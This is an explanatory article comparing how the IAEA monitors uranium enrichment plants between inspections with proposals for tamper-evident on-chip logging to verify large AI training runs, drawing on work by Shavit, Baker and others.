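# From unattended nuclear safeguards monitoring to on-chip logging of AI training

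## What are unattended safeguards monitoring and on-chip logging?

Unattended safeguards monitoring is the use of cameras, seals and automatic instruments to record what happens at a nuclear plant while no inspector is present. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna-based body that checks whether states keep their nuclear material in peaceful use, has worked this way for decades. On-chip logging is a newer idea, from the field of AI governance. The processors that train large AI models would keep a sparse record of that training, and an inspector could check the record weeks or months afterwards. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, gave the idea a detailed technical design. (Chinchilla is a large language model that the company DeepMind trained in 2022.)

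Both methods are meant for equipment that can be used for either permitted or forbidden purposes and that inspectors cannot watch in person all year.

### Uranium enrichment and safeguards

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Only 0.711% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that can sustain a chain reaction in a reactor or a bomb. Most power reactors need a higher share of uranium-235, around 3.5 to 5% (Rapisarda 2024, *IAEA safeguards*), and raising that share is called enrichment. Plants usually enrich uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that slightly separate uranium-235 from the heavier uranium-238 in uranium hexafluoride gas. One centrifuge achieves very little, so a plant links many of them into a cascade, where each machine passes slightly richer gas to the next.

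The same process can enrich uranium beyond 5%. The IAEA (2022) sets its main threshold at 20%, classing uranium below that level as low enriched and uranium at or above it as high enriched. It calls high enriched uranium "direct use" material, meaning that a state could make a nuclear explosive from it without enriching it further. For planning purposes, the agency treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in this form as roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out the possibility of making a bomb.

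A plant that makes reactor fuel is therefore also a potential weapons plant. Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that an operator can rearrange fuel-making centrifuges to produce weapon-usable uranium. One country's enrichment program can cover a wide range. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran's stock of uranium hexafluoride in June 2025 included about 6,024 kilograms enriched up to 5%, 184 kilograms up to 20% and 441 kilograms up to 60%. The 60% material contains roughly ten times the agency's planning amount of 25 kilograms of uranium-235. But the enrichment level alone does not show what the uranium is for, because a research reactor in Tehran runs on 20% fuel.

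Safeguards are the technical measures the IAEA uses to verify that states keep their promises about nuclear material. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, requires its members without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities. At a known plant, the agency mainly worries that someone will divert material from peaceful use or misuse the plant itself, according to its *Safeguards explained*.

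The work starts with a declaration in which the state reports how much nuclear material it has and where, based on accounts it requires each plant's operator to keep. Inspectors then count and weigh items, take samples, and compare the results with the declaration to check whether it is correct and complete. Baker gives a good reason for building the system on the word of the party under suspicion. A state that means to cheat has to tell detailed lies about particular places and quantities, and a single inspection can expose such a lie.

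The IAEA aims to provide credible assurance, not certainty, and it expects the risk of early detection to deter a state that is considering a violation.

### Recording between visits

In 2024 the IAEA applied safeguards for 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field, at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. That is an average of between two and three per location, though the number varies because the agency sets the intensity of its work state by state. A centrifuge plant can run day and night, and most of its operation goes on with no inspector in the building.

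Containment and surveillance fill much of the gap. The IAEA defines containment as the structural features of a plant, container or piece of equipment that prevent anyone from reaching or moving an item undetected. Surveillance means collecting information by direct observation or with recording devices, especially cameras. The agency also installs unattended monitoring systems, which take measurements continuously without an inspector present. The IAEA's *Surveying Safeguarded Material 24/7* gives an undated count of over 1,400 cameras and more than 23,000 seals worldwide. Some of the equipment sends its data directly to the agency if the state agrees. Inspectors collect the rest on their next visit.

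A seal joins the moving parts of a container, such as its lid and body. A determined person could break the seal, but should not be able to open the container and close it again without leaving a trace. Equipment with this property is tamper-evident, meaning that it may fail to prevent interference but shows afterwards that interference took place.

All this equipment is meant to maintain what the agency calls continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record that keeps an earlier measurement valid. Suppose an inspector measures the uranium in a cylinder in March and seals it. If the seal is intact in September, the March figure still holds and nobody needs to measure the uranium again. If the seal is broken, the agency can no longer rely on that figure and has to repeat the measurement. A broken seal doesn't prove wrongdoing, because seals also break by accident and in emergencies.

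That remedy requires access, which the agency lost in Iran. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors after Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. A year later the IAEA reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge over all previously declared material at the affected facilities and could not give the size, composition or whereabouts of the enriched stock. Inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites in November 2026, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026). Records made in inspectors' absence are useful only if inspectors can eventually read them and follow up on what they show.

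### What training looks like from outside

A modern AI model is a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets these weights. The computer runs the network on a batch of data, measures how far its output is from the target, works out which way to change each weight to reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly. A large training run repeats this step, batch after batch, thousands or even millions of times over weeks or months.

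Developers do this on AI chips, which are specialized data-center processors such as Nvidia's H100. Fast connections let hundreds or thousands of these chips work on one model together. A large model has too many weights to fit in one chip's memory, so developers split them into portions called weight shards and place one on each chip. A shard is a list of millions or billions of numbers, which the chip updates after every training step. At any moment, each chip's memory therefore holds part of the model's current state.

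Training at this scale is hard to hide. Shavit includes a projection for a model with a trillion weights, which would take about 1.27 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ of the relevant operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ per day, so the run would occupy about 4,000 chips for a year even if every chip worked at full speed. That many chips need a data center and an organization to run it, and a government can usually locate both.

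Locating a data center does not reveal what is being trained inside it. Shavit writes that there is "no easily-observable difference" between training a model for social benefit and training one for criminal misuse. The two runs need the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. But the rules that a government or a treaty might set concern features that are hidden from view, such as the total amount of computation, whether the training text contained code for cyberattacks, or how well the finished model performs on an agreed test. Baker's examples include a rule that training must stop once a model's offensive cyber abilities reach a set level, which nobody could check by looking at the racks.

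The dual-use problem is in some ways worse for AI training than for enrichment. An instrument on a pipe can measure how enriched uranium is, but a model's weights do not readily show what data produced them. Once a forbidden model exists, its owner can copy the weights undetectably and run the model on consumer hardware, which is why Shavit concentrates on the training stage. Each training step also overwrites the previous weights. An inspector who doubts an old uranium measurement can usually go back to the cylinder, but one who reaches a data center a month after a training run may find the chips doing other work, with nothing left to examine unless someone saved the earlier weights.

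### The proposal for a record on the chip

The on-chip design combines a few standard tools from computer security. The first is firmware, the software that runs beneath the user's programs and controls the chip. A manufacturer can build a chip that runs only firmware with the manufacturer's digital signature, a code that outsiders can check but cannot forge. Nvidia has used such a mechanism to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics processors.

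A hash is a short fingerprint of a larger body of data, which anyone can compute with a public formula. The same data always give the same hash, and changing a single number gives a different one. There is no practical way to recover the data from the hash, so an inspector who holds only the hash of a weight shard learns nothing about the model. But if the operator later hands over a shard, the inspector can compute its hash and see whether it matches.

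Attestation is a chip's signed statement of which firmware or code it is running. It lets someone remotely check that the logging software is in place without having to trust the operator. The IAEA must similarly be able to confirm that data from its own instruments are genuine and come from a particular device.

Under the proposal, the firmware on each AI chip pauses the chip at random moments and saves a copy of its weight shard, called a weight snapshot, in storage that the operator controls. The firmware also computes the snapshot's hash and keeps it where the operator cannot alter it. Later, inspectors choose a random sample of the operator's chips, read the hashes and ask the operator to account for each one with a training transcript, which consists of the code, settings, ordered data and intermediate checkpoints that produced the weights. A separate register of chip ownership is meant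 to prevent the operator from training on chips that the inspectors do not know about. If the operator carried out a large forbidden run, at least one chip in the sample should, with high probability, hold a trace of it.

Shavit calls the operator the "Prover" and the inspector the "Verifier", and assumes the operator is willing to break the rules, but only if it can still appear to comply. The design is meant to work even if the operator has the help of a government's hackers. It is a high-level plan that lists unsolved problems, and it leaves out small-scale training. It also cannot cover the hundreds of thousands of AI chips that companies had sold by 2023, many of them without the necessary security features.

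The design depends mainly on three assumptions, about storage, tamper resistance and the frequency of inspection. The operator stores the full snapshots, so the inspector depends on the operator to keep them and produce them on request. Shavit would treat a refusal as an indication of guilt, as a financial auditor might.

Tampering is hard to prevent because the operator has the chips in its own building. Hardware security specialists generally accept that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its signed firmware and its attestation. The proposal therefore relies on a weaker property, that most such attacks damage the chip in ways a later inspection would find.

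That inspection has to happen often enough. In Shavit's worked example, inspectors draw a fresh sample of chips in every 30-day monitoring period, and they must examine more chips if the rules cover smaller training runs.

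## How does the IAEA watch an enrichment plant when no inspector is there?

Uranium enters and leaves a centrifuge plant in large metal cylinders, and the IAEA's equipment tracks both the cylinders and the gas that flows between them. The operator connects a full cylinder to the plant's pipes and warms it, so that uranium hexafluoride flows into the centrifuge cascades as a gas. The cascades separate the gas into enriched product and leftover uranium, called tails, which has a lower proportion of uranium-235 than the gas that went in. The operator collects the product and tails in other cylinders and weighs them.

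*Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants Inspection Frequency and Remote Monitoring Issues* (Boyer, Erpenbeck and colleagues, 2010) calculates how many cylinders move through three model plants each year. The smallest plant takes in 115 cylinders of natural uranium and fills 53 with product and 106 with tails. The feed contains 6,566 kilograms of uranium-235, which equals the 3,676 kilograms in the product plus the 2,890 kilograms in the tails. Inspectors can use this balance as a test, because any uranium-235 that went in but did not come out in the product or tails must be somewhere else.

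The test is weaker for larger plants. Weighing and sampling always carry some error, and Boyer and colleagues put the standard error in a year's balance at 13 kilograms of uranium-235 for the smallest plant and 236 kilograms for the largest, which has 18 times the capacity. The IAEA's planning amount is 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for low enriched uranium and 25 kilograms for high enriched uranium. An operator of the largest plant could remove 75 kilograms and the loss would look like measurement error. An operator could also bring in extra uranium without recording it, enrich it and take it away, and the accounts would still balance. Boyer and colleagues rank a third possibility, secret production of high enriched uranium, as the greatest concern.

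### Cameras

The IAEA installs cameras in storage areas and at every point that nuclear material can pass through in a plant. In an enrichment plant, these are the places where cylinders stand, connect to the pipes, or enter and leave the building. Some cameras have a fish-eye lens to cover a wide area.

The cameras take still pictures at fixed intervals, from one second to ten minutes or more. The agency uses shorter intervals in enrichment plants than in storage areas, where moving anything may first require setting up a crane, which a camera would catch even at long intervals. As a general rule, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Containment and Surveillance* (2013), the interval must be shorter than the time needed for the fastest possible removal of the material. Inspectors also need two pictures of a moving item to tell which way it went.

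The IAEA prefers still images to continuous video because stills use less battery power, are easier to process, and are already numerous. Over a three-month absence, a camera that takes a picture every ten minutes produces about 13,000, and one that takes a picture every second produces about 7.8 million.

Storage used to severely limit how often cameras could take pictures. Richter's *Containment and Surveillance* describes the Minolta film cameras that the agency adopted in the 1970s. Later models held 7,200 frames, enough for one picture every 18 minutes over three months. That is too slow for a room where staff can move a cylinder between pictures.

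Today's cameras store their pictures digitally at the plant until an inspector collects them or a data link transmits them. In early 2020, as the coronavirus pandemic began to disrupt travel, the agency serviced its newer cameras in Iran and enlarged their storage so they could run for up to four months without a visit. That detail comes from a comment posted under an article by Rauf (2020), a former head of verification policy at the IAEA.

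A camera that stopped during a power cut would leave a gap in the record, and an operator could cause one deliberately. The agency's current camera model, the Next Generation Surveillance System, therefore has batteries that can run it for long periods without outside power.

Software first marks the pictures in which something moved, and inspectors compare those with the operations that the plant reported for the same time. Some systems also save a picture only when the scene changes or when another device, such as a radiation detector, triggers the camera. Richter says this can cut the number of pictures by up to a factor of 20, which would reduce 7.8 million to about 390,000. But an event that doesn't set off the trigger leaves no picture. More recently, the agency has begun to search the images with deep learning, in which a neural network learns from examples. By mid-2025 it had authorized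 the method at seven facilities in Canada and validated it for one in Japan, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

Cameras can record that a cylinder moved. They cannot show how much uranium it contains or how enriched the uranium is.

### Seals

Inspectors use seals to keep their measurements of a cylinder's contents valid between visits. Richter's list of equipment for different types of plant includes seals for uranium hexafluoride cylinders, both in storage and during handling. The agency also seals its own instruments.

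A passive seal needs no power. The most common type is the metal cap seal, which the IAEA adapted from a US tax service seal and has used since 1966. A wire runs through the container's closure, and the ends of the wire lock inside a small metal cap. The inner surfaces of each cap carry unique markings, which the agency records before it issues the seal. At the next inspection, the inspector replaces the seal and brings the old one back to Vienna, where staff check the markings against the record. In 2016 the agency was using about 16,000 of these seals a year.

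The result of checking a metal cap seal arrives only after the inspector has left, so the agency has looked for seals that inspectors can check at the plant. One, the COBRA seal, uses a cable of many optical fibers. Closing the seal drives a blade through some of the fibers at random, so light shone through the cable makes a pattern that is very hard to copy. The inspector photographs the pattern when closing the seal and compares that photograph with one taken later. The agency is gradually replacing the metal cap with a newer passive seal that inspectors can also verify on the spot.

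Electronic seals contain a battery, a clock and a memory. The IAEA's electronic optical seal sends a pulse of light through a loop of fiber at short intervals. If the pulse doesn't come back, the loop is open, and the seal records the date, time and duration of the opening. The agency can let an operator open and close such a seal without an inspector present, because the inspector can later compare the recorded openings with the ones the operator declared. A passive seal would have to be replaced after every opening. The IAEA has started to replace the electronic optical seal with a newer model, which it had installed at eight facilities in four states by mid-2025.

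Passive and electronic seals differ most when someone has opened a container. Suppose an inspector seals two cylinders in March, one with each type, and a worker opens both on 10 June. In September the inspector finds the passive seal broken and can conclude only that someone opened that cylinder in the past six months. The electronic seal records the day and hour, so the inspector can look up the camera pictures from that hour. Neither seal shows who opened the cylinder or what they took out.

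An intact seal of either type is evidence that nobody opened the closure it protects, but someone could still cut through the container wall and repair it. Sandia's overview treats the container as no less important than its seal, and describes checking containers as a complex problem that still gets too little attention. It is difficult partly because the operator usually chooses and owns the container.

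### Measuring enrichment in the pipe

The agency long relied on samples to measure enrichment itself. Inspectors took a small amount of material and shipped it to laboratories in Austria for analysis. The IAEA says this took three weeks or longer for samples from Iran, mostly because of the shipping.

The On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM) measures the gas while it flows. It clamps around a pipe and combines three readings.

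A sodium iodide detector counts the 186-kiloelectronvolt gamma rays that uranium-235 emits as it decays. The count rate is proportional to the amount of uranium-235 in the stretch of pipe the detector monitors. But a high count could mean either that the gas is highly enriched or that the pipe contains a lot of gas.

Pressure and temperature sensors settle which it is. In a thin gas, the number of molecules in a fixed volume is proportional to the pressure divided by the absolute temperature. Each molecule of uranium hexafluoride contains one uranium atom, so the two readings give the total amount of uranium in the pipe. The enrichment is the ratio of the two amounts:

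enrichment = constant × gamma count rate × temperature ÷ pressure

Technicians can find the constant by calibrating the device for the pipe. Suppose it counts 1,000 gamma rays a minute when the gas is enriched to 3.67%. If it later counts 1,360 a minute at the same temperature and pressure, the enrichment has risen to 3.67% × 1.36, or about 5%. If the pressure had also risen by 36%, the extra gas would account for the higher count, and the enrichment would still be 3.67%.

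OLEM drew on lessons from the design and upkeep of earlier devices, including the Continuous Enrichment Monitor (CEMO) and the Cascade Header Enrichment Monitor (CHEM), according to *On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* by Ely, Lebrun and colleagues (2014). OLEM needs no radioactive source of its own, which makes it safer to maintain, and it is more precise than the older meters. American national laboratories originally developed it to monitor an agreement with Russia on diluting high enriched uranium, according to *OLEM* (2016) by the NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear security.

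The IAEA can place the monitors on the pipes that carry feed into a cascade hall and product and tails out of it. *Enrichment Measurement with the On-Line Enrichment Monitor (OLEM)* (Lebrun, Moeslinger and colleagues, 2016) explains that the device sits outside the hall because technicians can reach it more easily there. This also keeps the technicians away from the centrifuges, whose design operators guard closely.

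The monitor measures only the gas in its own pipe, so it would miss high enriched uranium that an operator drew off by another route inside the hall. It also measures concentration but not the quantity that has passed, so its readings would stay normal if an operator secretly fed in extra uranium and enriched it to the declared level.

To catch that, inspectors also need weights or flow rates. Lebrun and colleagues note that these would allow a near-real-time balance of uranium-235 for the whole hall. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2010 that an unobtrusive flow meter for thin uranium gas had been "an elusive technical goal for years". They expected the best accuracy from combining the operator's scales with an enrichment monitor, provided inspectors could authenticate the scales.

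The first OLEM went into service at Natanz in Iran in January 2016. Under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, its 2015 agreement with six world powers and the European Union, Iran had promised to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67%, and the IAEA had sped up the device's development to check this. The agency kept taking some samples because laboratory analysis is more precise. It planned to install the monitor in other countries later.

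### Protecting the instruments and their data

All this equipment spends months in a building owned by the inspected party, so the IAEA has to detect tampering with the instruments and with the data they send out.

At Natanz, the IAEA put every component of OLEM in a sealed, tamper-evident box and joined the boxes with special tubing. A special paint on the equipment shows attempts to tamper with it. The computer that calculates and stores the results is in a separate tamper-evident cabinet, also under IAEA seal.

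The newer cameras also have a secure core inside the outer housing. The core contains the optical sensor, the critical electronics and the secret keys that the camera uses to protect its data, along with an active mechanism that detects attempts to get in. Protecting the keys matters more than protecting any single picture, because anyone who obtained the keys could produce false pictures that would pass every later check.

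Data from a sensor typically travel along a cable to a collection computer in the plant, and then perhaps over the internet to the IAEA in Vienna. If the computer were the first device to sign the data, an operator could cut the cable and feed the computer false readings. Sandia's overview therefore recommends that the sensor unit sign its data inside its own tamper-evident enclosure. Inspectors can then detect any change made after signing, and the agency can use ordinary commercial computers and networks for the rest of the system. Where a sensor cannot sign its own data, the cable has to run through metal conduit that inspectors examine by eye, and the overview calls for a better method.

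A valid signature shows that the data are genuine, but not that they are new. An operator could record signed pictures on a day when nothing happens and send them again the next day. The signed data therefore need a time stamp or a running number, which also exposes missing and delayed pictures. A signature also does not help if someone holds a photograph of an empty room in front of the lens, because the camera will sign its picture of the photograph. Inspectors have to guard against this by choosing where to place the camera and by comparing its pictures with data from other instruments.

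Encryption keeps outsiders from reading the data. The IAEA's *Safeguards Techniques and Equipment* (2011) explains that the data may cross unsecured lines and that states want assurance of confidentiality. Encryption therefore protects the operator and the state, while the signature mainly protects the inspector against the operator. The newer cameras use three layers of cryptographic protection to meet both needs.

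Equipment can also fail by accident, and a gap in the data looks much the same whatever caused it. The IAEA reports that its digital cameras, electronic seals and unattended instruments exceeded 99.9% availability in the year to June 2025. It calculates this from the number of failures divided by the number of times it used a system, so the figure doesn't measure hours lost.

### Sending data away from the plant

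Remote data transmission sends data from unattended equipment to the agency's headquarters or regional offices, so inspectors do not have to collect it at the plant. It also gives early warning when an instrument begins to fail. In recent years the agency has moved towards reading cameras and sensors directly where it can. The connection usually runs over the internet through a virtual private network, an encrypted channel that replaced expensive telephone and satellite links.

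The IAEA maintained nearly 1,400 surveillance cameras and verified more than 24,000 seals in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). In its latest published count, the IAEA reports that it monitored 165 facilities remotely in 2023, up from 137 in 2018. These totals cover every type of facility, including reactors and fuel stores, with no separate figures for enrichment plants.

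The IAEA had 17 enrichment plants under safeguards in 2009, so unless that number has risen steeply, they can be only a small part of the 165. The uses of remote transmission that the agency described in 2025 include power reactors in the United Arab Emirates, a spent fuel store in Ukraine and a fuel factory under construction in Japan.

Baker lists cameras without live remote feeds among the precautions that protect an operator's secrets. This is compatible with the IAEA's count, because remote monitoring at a reactor doesn't show that an enrichment plant allows it too. Natanz is an example of the restriction. OLEM can send enrichment readings to Vienna in real time, but an IAEA report from early 2020, quoted by Rauf, describes Iran's enrichment monitors and electronic seals as devices that "communicate their status within nuclear sites". One reader commented under Rauf's article that inspectors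 had to get into Natanz despite the pandemic because the monitors reported only on site. Rauf also lists Iran among the 29 states with remote data links in 2018, so the country allowed them somewhere.

Getting permission to transmit monitoring data from enrichment plants seems to be a bigger obstacle than the technology, and no public list shows which plants allow it. If the data stay on site, the state can also withhold them from inspectors altogether, as Iran later did.

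According to Boyer and colleagues, operators worry that sensitive data might leak during transmission, and that the IAEA might follow a plant's daily operations in near real time, which could harm the operator's commercial interests or security. Boyer and colleagues considered sending the data only once a week or once a month. For operators who were still uneasy, they also described a system of colored lights, in which IAEA headquarters would receive a single status each day and the detailed data less often. Yellow would mean that part of the system had failed but enough data remained to check the balance. Orange would mean that all data were missing for one or two of the three streams of feed, product and tails, and red that inspectors could no longer verify any of them. However, inspectors could not use a green light to confirm that the instruments had worked.

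The longer the delay in collecting data, the more a failure can lose. Boyer and colleagues estimated the effect of a complete system failure that lost one batch of data. At their largest plant, losing a week's batch would leave 19 product cylinders unverified, containing more than 16 planning amounts of low enriched uranium. Losing a month's batch would leave 80 cylinders unverified. They concluded that a large plant could tolerate at most one week of lost data a year, and a small plant about a month. But much of the loss is recoverable if the cylinders are still there and the operator has already committed to a record of their contents.

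### Mailbox declarations

In a mailbox declaration, a plant operator reports activity as work goes on, without knowing when inspectors will check the entries, and cannot change them afterwards. The IAEA introduced this method at enrichment plants, together with random inspections, to deal with operators who leave extra uranium out of their accounts entirely, so that the accounts still balance.

The middle one of Boyer and colleagues' model plants, for example, uses 690 cylinders of feed a year and fills 318 with product and 636 with tails, or roughly 13, 6 and 12 a week. Suppose the rules require the operator to declare each cylinder's number, weight and enrichment on the day it is filled, and to keep it on site for another week. By Friday the mailbox contains entries for six product cylinders, each holding about 1,390 kilograms of uranium enriched to 5%.

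Inspectors arrive unannounced on Friday afternoon and find seven full product cylinders. The seventh has no entry, and the operator can no longer add one. It holds about 69 kilograms of uranium-235, close to the planning amount of 75 kilograms.

With ordinary records, the operator could have waited to see whether an inspector came before recording the seventh cylinder. If none came, the cylinder would leave the plant unrecorded. If one did, the operator could quickly write an entry for it and call it part of normal production. The mailbox prevents that late entry. The operator might still try to move the cylinder out of sight while the inspectors are at the gate, but a camera at the exit would record that, and there is little time to do it because the inspectors get access soon after they arrive.

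The mailbox prevents the operator from tailoring entries to an inspection, but it doesn't ensure that the entries are true. Suppose there are six cylinders and six entries, but one cylinder contains less uranium than its entry states. Inspectors who weigh two cylinders at random have a one in three chance of choosing that one. If they weigh all six, they will find it, provided the shortfall is larger than the error of the scales.

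The method also depends on the cylinders staying on site. In this example an inspector can check only the past week's production, since older cylinders may be on their way to a customer. A longer holding period would let inspectors check more of the plant's output on each visit, but it would take up space and slow deliveries. Boyer and colleagues considered a stricter rule, under which the operator would hold all processed cylinders until the IAEA had confirmed that everything was in order, using data sent to it remotely. If the instruments failed in the meantime, inspectors could still measure the full product and tails cylinders. The feed would be harder to check, because by then its cylinders are empty and the uranium is mixed with the rest.

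Inspectors may eventually be able to check far more cylinders without being on site. Between July 2024 and June 2025, a US support program gave the IAEA an unattended system that measures the enrichment and uranium-235 mass of feed, product and tails cylinders at centrifuge plants. If the agency installs it at a point every cylinder must pass, it could compare each mailbox entry with its own measurement.

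## What did the early AI proposals take from nuclear safeguards?

The 2021 to 2023 proposals for verifying AI agreements took the idea of an international inspectorate, and much of how inspectors work, from nuclear arms control. The idea of having the chip keep a log came mostly from computer science. The earliest proposals did not deal with training.

### Looking for AI inside weapons

Mittelsteadt (2021), in *AI Verification*, asked how an inspector could tell whether a military drone contains AI, and what that AI controls. An inspector would need to know this to enforce a rule that only a human may decide to use force. No military is likely to let an inspector read all of a drone's software, and much of the code would be too complex to follow. Mittelsteadt therefore proposed that the owner open a few parts to inspection, such as the one that releases weapons, and keep the rest secret.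 The inspector would assume that AI could be running anywhere in the secret parts, and check that no command can pass from them to the weapons.

A cruder check is to look for AI chips. If the part of a drone that releases weapons has no AI chip and no connection to the rest of the drone, AI probably does not control it. This check mainly concerns chips that run finished models, not chips that train them.

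Either inspection shows only the drone's state that day, and the owner could install different software an hour later. Mittelsteadt therefore suggested that the inspector keep a hash of the approved code and compare it with a hash of the drone's code at the next visit. Mittelsteadt also described two theoretical devices. A "hashing device" attached to the drone could compute the hash from time to time and broadcast it. A sensor could pick up the faint electromagnetic radiation that a computer gives off as it works, and alert inspectors to unfamiliar patterns. In research funded by DARPA, a US military research agency, a similar method detected malware more than 99% of the time, but Mittelsteadt warned that worn circuits, power lines and radar jamming could change the signal.

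The stored hash works much like an IAEA seal, because it keeps an earlier inspection valid as long as nothing changes. However, Mittelsteadt took it from anti-tamper software, and used the Chemical Weapons Convention to illustrate how slow it is to comply with arms control. The method also requires the code to stay the same, so it would not work for a model in training, whose weights keep changing. Mittelsteadt's scheme does not record what a chip has computed.

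In *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, which is also about military AI, Lamberth and Scharre (2023) cited safeguards inspections of civilian nuclear activity as evidence that states sometimes accept intrusive access. But they thought software would be harder to inspect, because a state can update it after the inspectors leave, far faster than it can build an enrichment plant.

One of their remedies was to put devices on military systems that would alert inspectors to any change in the software. Another was to build the permitted functions into hardware that nobody can reprogram. They saw a danger that if a country made a routine improvement to its weapons' software just before a conflict, its rivals might take the alert as proof of cheating.

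When Lamberth and Scharre turned to AI chips, they focused mainly on restricting who could get them, as the United States had done with its October 2022 export controls on China. They argued that such restrictions could work even if some chips slipped through, because a forbidden project would need a great many. They cited Shavit's paper, which had just appeared, for ways to regulate those who already had large numbers of chips. They did not themselves propose a log of chip activity.

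### Two papers that cite each other

Other researchers had already used nuclear arms control as a case study for AI, but Baker found no work that looked closely at verification. Baker then examined it closely in a study done mainly under contract to OpenAI's policy research team, though the views are Baker's own. The study covers treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, American treaties with the Soviet Union and Russia that limited missiles and warheads, and bans on nuclear tests.

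Baker and Shavit published within weeks of each other in 2023, and each cites the other's work as closely related. Baker credits Shavit with informing the study's ideas about hardware-based verification, relies on Shavit's paper to explain how a chip could help verify compliance, and adapts Shavit's formula for the number of chips to inspect. Shavit cites Baker for lessons from nuclear arms control. Baker therefore took the chip record in the nuclear study from Shavit's technical design.

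### Nuclear methods applied to chips

Baker's most detailed borrowing is a system of verified accounts for AI chips, much like the IAEA's for uranium. Under a hypothetical treaty, states would ensure that every advanced AI chip had a unique identifier and would report its location. Data-center-grade chips would be allowed only in factories, data centers, storage sites and sites that destroy old chips, or in transit between them. Inspectors would look for large numbers of chips in undeclared places and large numbers of altered chips in declared ones. Baker offers this to show what familiar methods could do, not as a policy suggestion.

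The scheme is designed around the ways an operator or a state might cheat. For example, a chip factory could report fewer chips than it makes, so instruments on its machines would count the output and monitors at the gates would check what leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly stationed monitors outside a few of each other's missile plants.

An operator could also remove declared chips from a data center. To detect this, inspectors would choose chip identifiers at random and ask to see those chips, a check that Baker takes from Shavit. The operator might reply that the chips had just been shipped elsewhere. To rule out that excuse, each site would have to keep new chips for a minimum period before shipping them.

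Baker compares this rule to the mailbox declarations used at enrichment plants, but only the holding period comes from them. Shavit's hashes are the closest match in the chip proposals to a mailbox's fixed entries, since they also exist before the operator knows whether inspectors will choose a given chip.

Undeclared chips might be hidden at a declared data center, among the other servers or in a room that supposedly has none. Inspectors would count chips, read identifiers, compare the building with its declared floor plan and watch the exits in case someone moved chips out before the inspectors reached them. To find undeclared data centers, Baker suggests using satellite images, records of equipment purchases and inspections of suspect sites.

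Baker counts at least five layers of defense against a large hidden stock of chips. At least two would catch chips on their way to an undeclared site, at least two more would catch them once they were there, and the last is information from people such as whistleblowers. Only three layers protect against tampering at declared sites: inspections of randomly chosen chips, cameras, and information from people.

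The number of layers is a poor guide to the system's reliability, because several could fail together. A government that controlled a site and could intimidate its staff might defeat the cameras and silence the whistleblowers at the same time. Baker judges that some of the layers could each detect at least 90% of attempted violations, but bases this on how similar methods have worked in arms control, not on trials with chips.

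These layers are all meant to keep chips intact and where inspectors can find them, but none would show what a chip had computed.

### Where the log came from

To find that out, Baker turns to mechanisms built into the chips, such as "a tamper-evident log of chip activity". Baker does not trace the log to any nuclear instrument. According to an appendix on the analogy, one of the main differences between the two fields is that AI inspectors may have to detect some violations from limited access to code, hardware or models. Nuclear inspectors have never had to do this, and Baker writes that their experience "offers no obvious analogues".

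Shavit also uses the IAEA mainly as a precedent for an institution. The paper opens with the dual use of centrifuges, and cites the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections as evidence that states can police one use of a technology while benefiting from the other. Shavit later estimates that about 232 inspectors could monitor the world's AI chips for very large training runs, compared with the 280 inspectors the IAEA had in 2021. Shavit's other precedents include financial audits and Russia's acceptance of random American missile inspections.

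The parts of the log itself come from different sources. Shavit describes the method for checking a training transcript as "heavily inspired" by Proof-of-Learning, a technique for showing that someone trained a model. The signed firmware and attestation are standard features of secure hardware. Shavit uses Apple's App Store to illustrate the idea that a chip might run only programs that a trusted party has approved.

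On-chip logging was therefore only partly modeled on the monitoring of enrichment plants. The inspection procedure is very close to the IAEA's: the operator declares what it has, inspectors check a random sample, and a refusal to cooperate counts against the operator. But Shavit's account of how a chip would make its log does not mention any IAEA camera, seal or enrichment monitor. Another important difference is that the IAEA brings its own instruments into a plant and seals them, while the chip that keeps the log belongs to the operator and also does the training.

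### Baker's case for qualified optimism

For each of the main obstacles to verifying AI agreements, Baker asks whether some nuclear verification system was adopted and worked despite facing one at least as difficult. If so, Baker calls the obstacle manageable. Baker argues that secrecy, cost and the lack of legal precedent would all be manageable by this test, given enough preparation.

The nuclear record offers encouraging examples of states being open despite concerns about secrecy. Nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where they kept their nuclear weapons. States have let inspectors and cameras near secret centrifuge designs. Under New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia, inspectors could count the warheads on an opened missile while a soft cover hid what they looked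 like. Baker infers that data center owners could also accept inspectors nearby, as long as inspecting a chip did not expose the owner's models or data.

Baker roughly estimates that the cost of inspections would be in the same range as the IAEA's, provided that the rules apply only to very large training runs and engineers keep down the cost of building and using the chip mechanisms.

The remedy for the lack of precedent is to begin with a modest system that governments can easily expand. IAEA safeguards at first covered only research reactors and were extended to all declared nuclear facilities during the 1960s. The superpowers accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before inspections of long-range ones. Baker also found that IAEA members could adopt some changes by majority vote, while others needed ratification by national legislatures. Those needing ratification took years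 longer and are still less widely applied, which is a reason to give an AI inspectorate flexible powers from the start.

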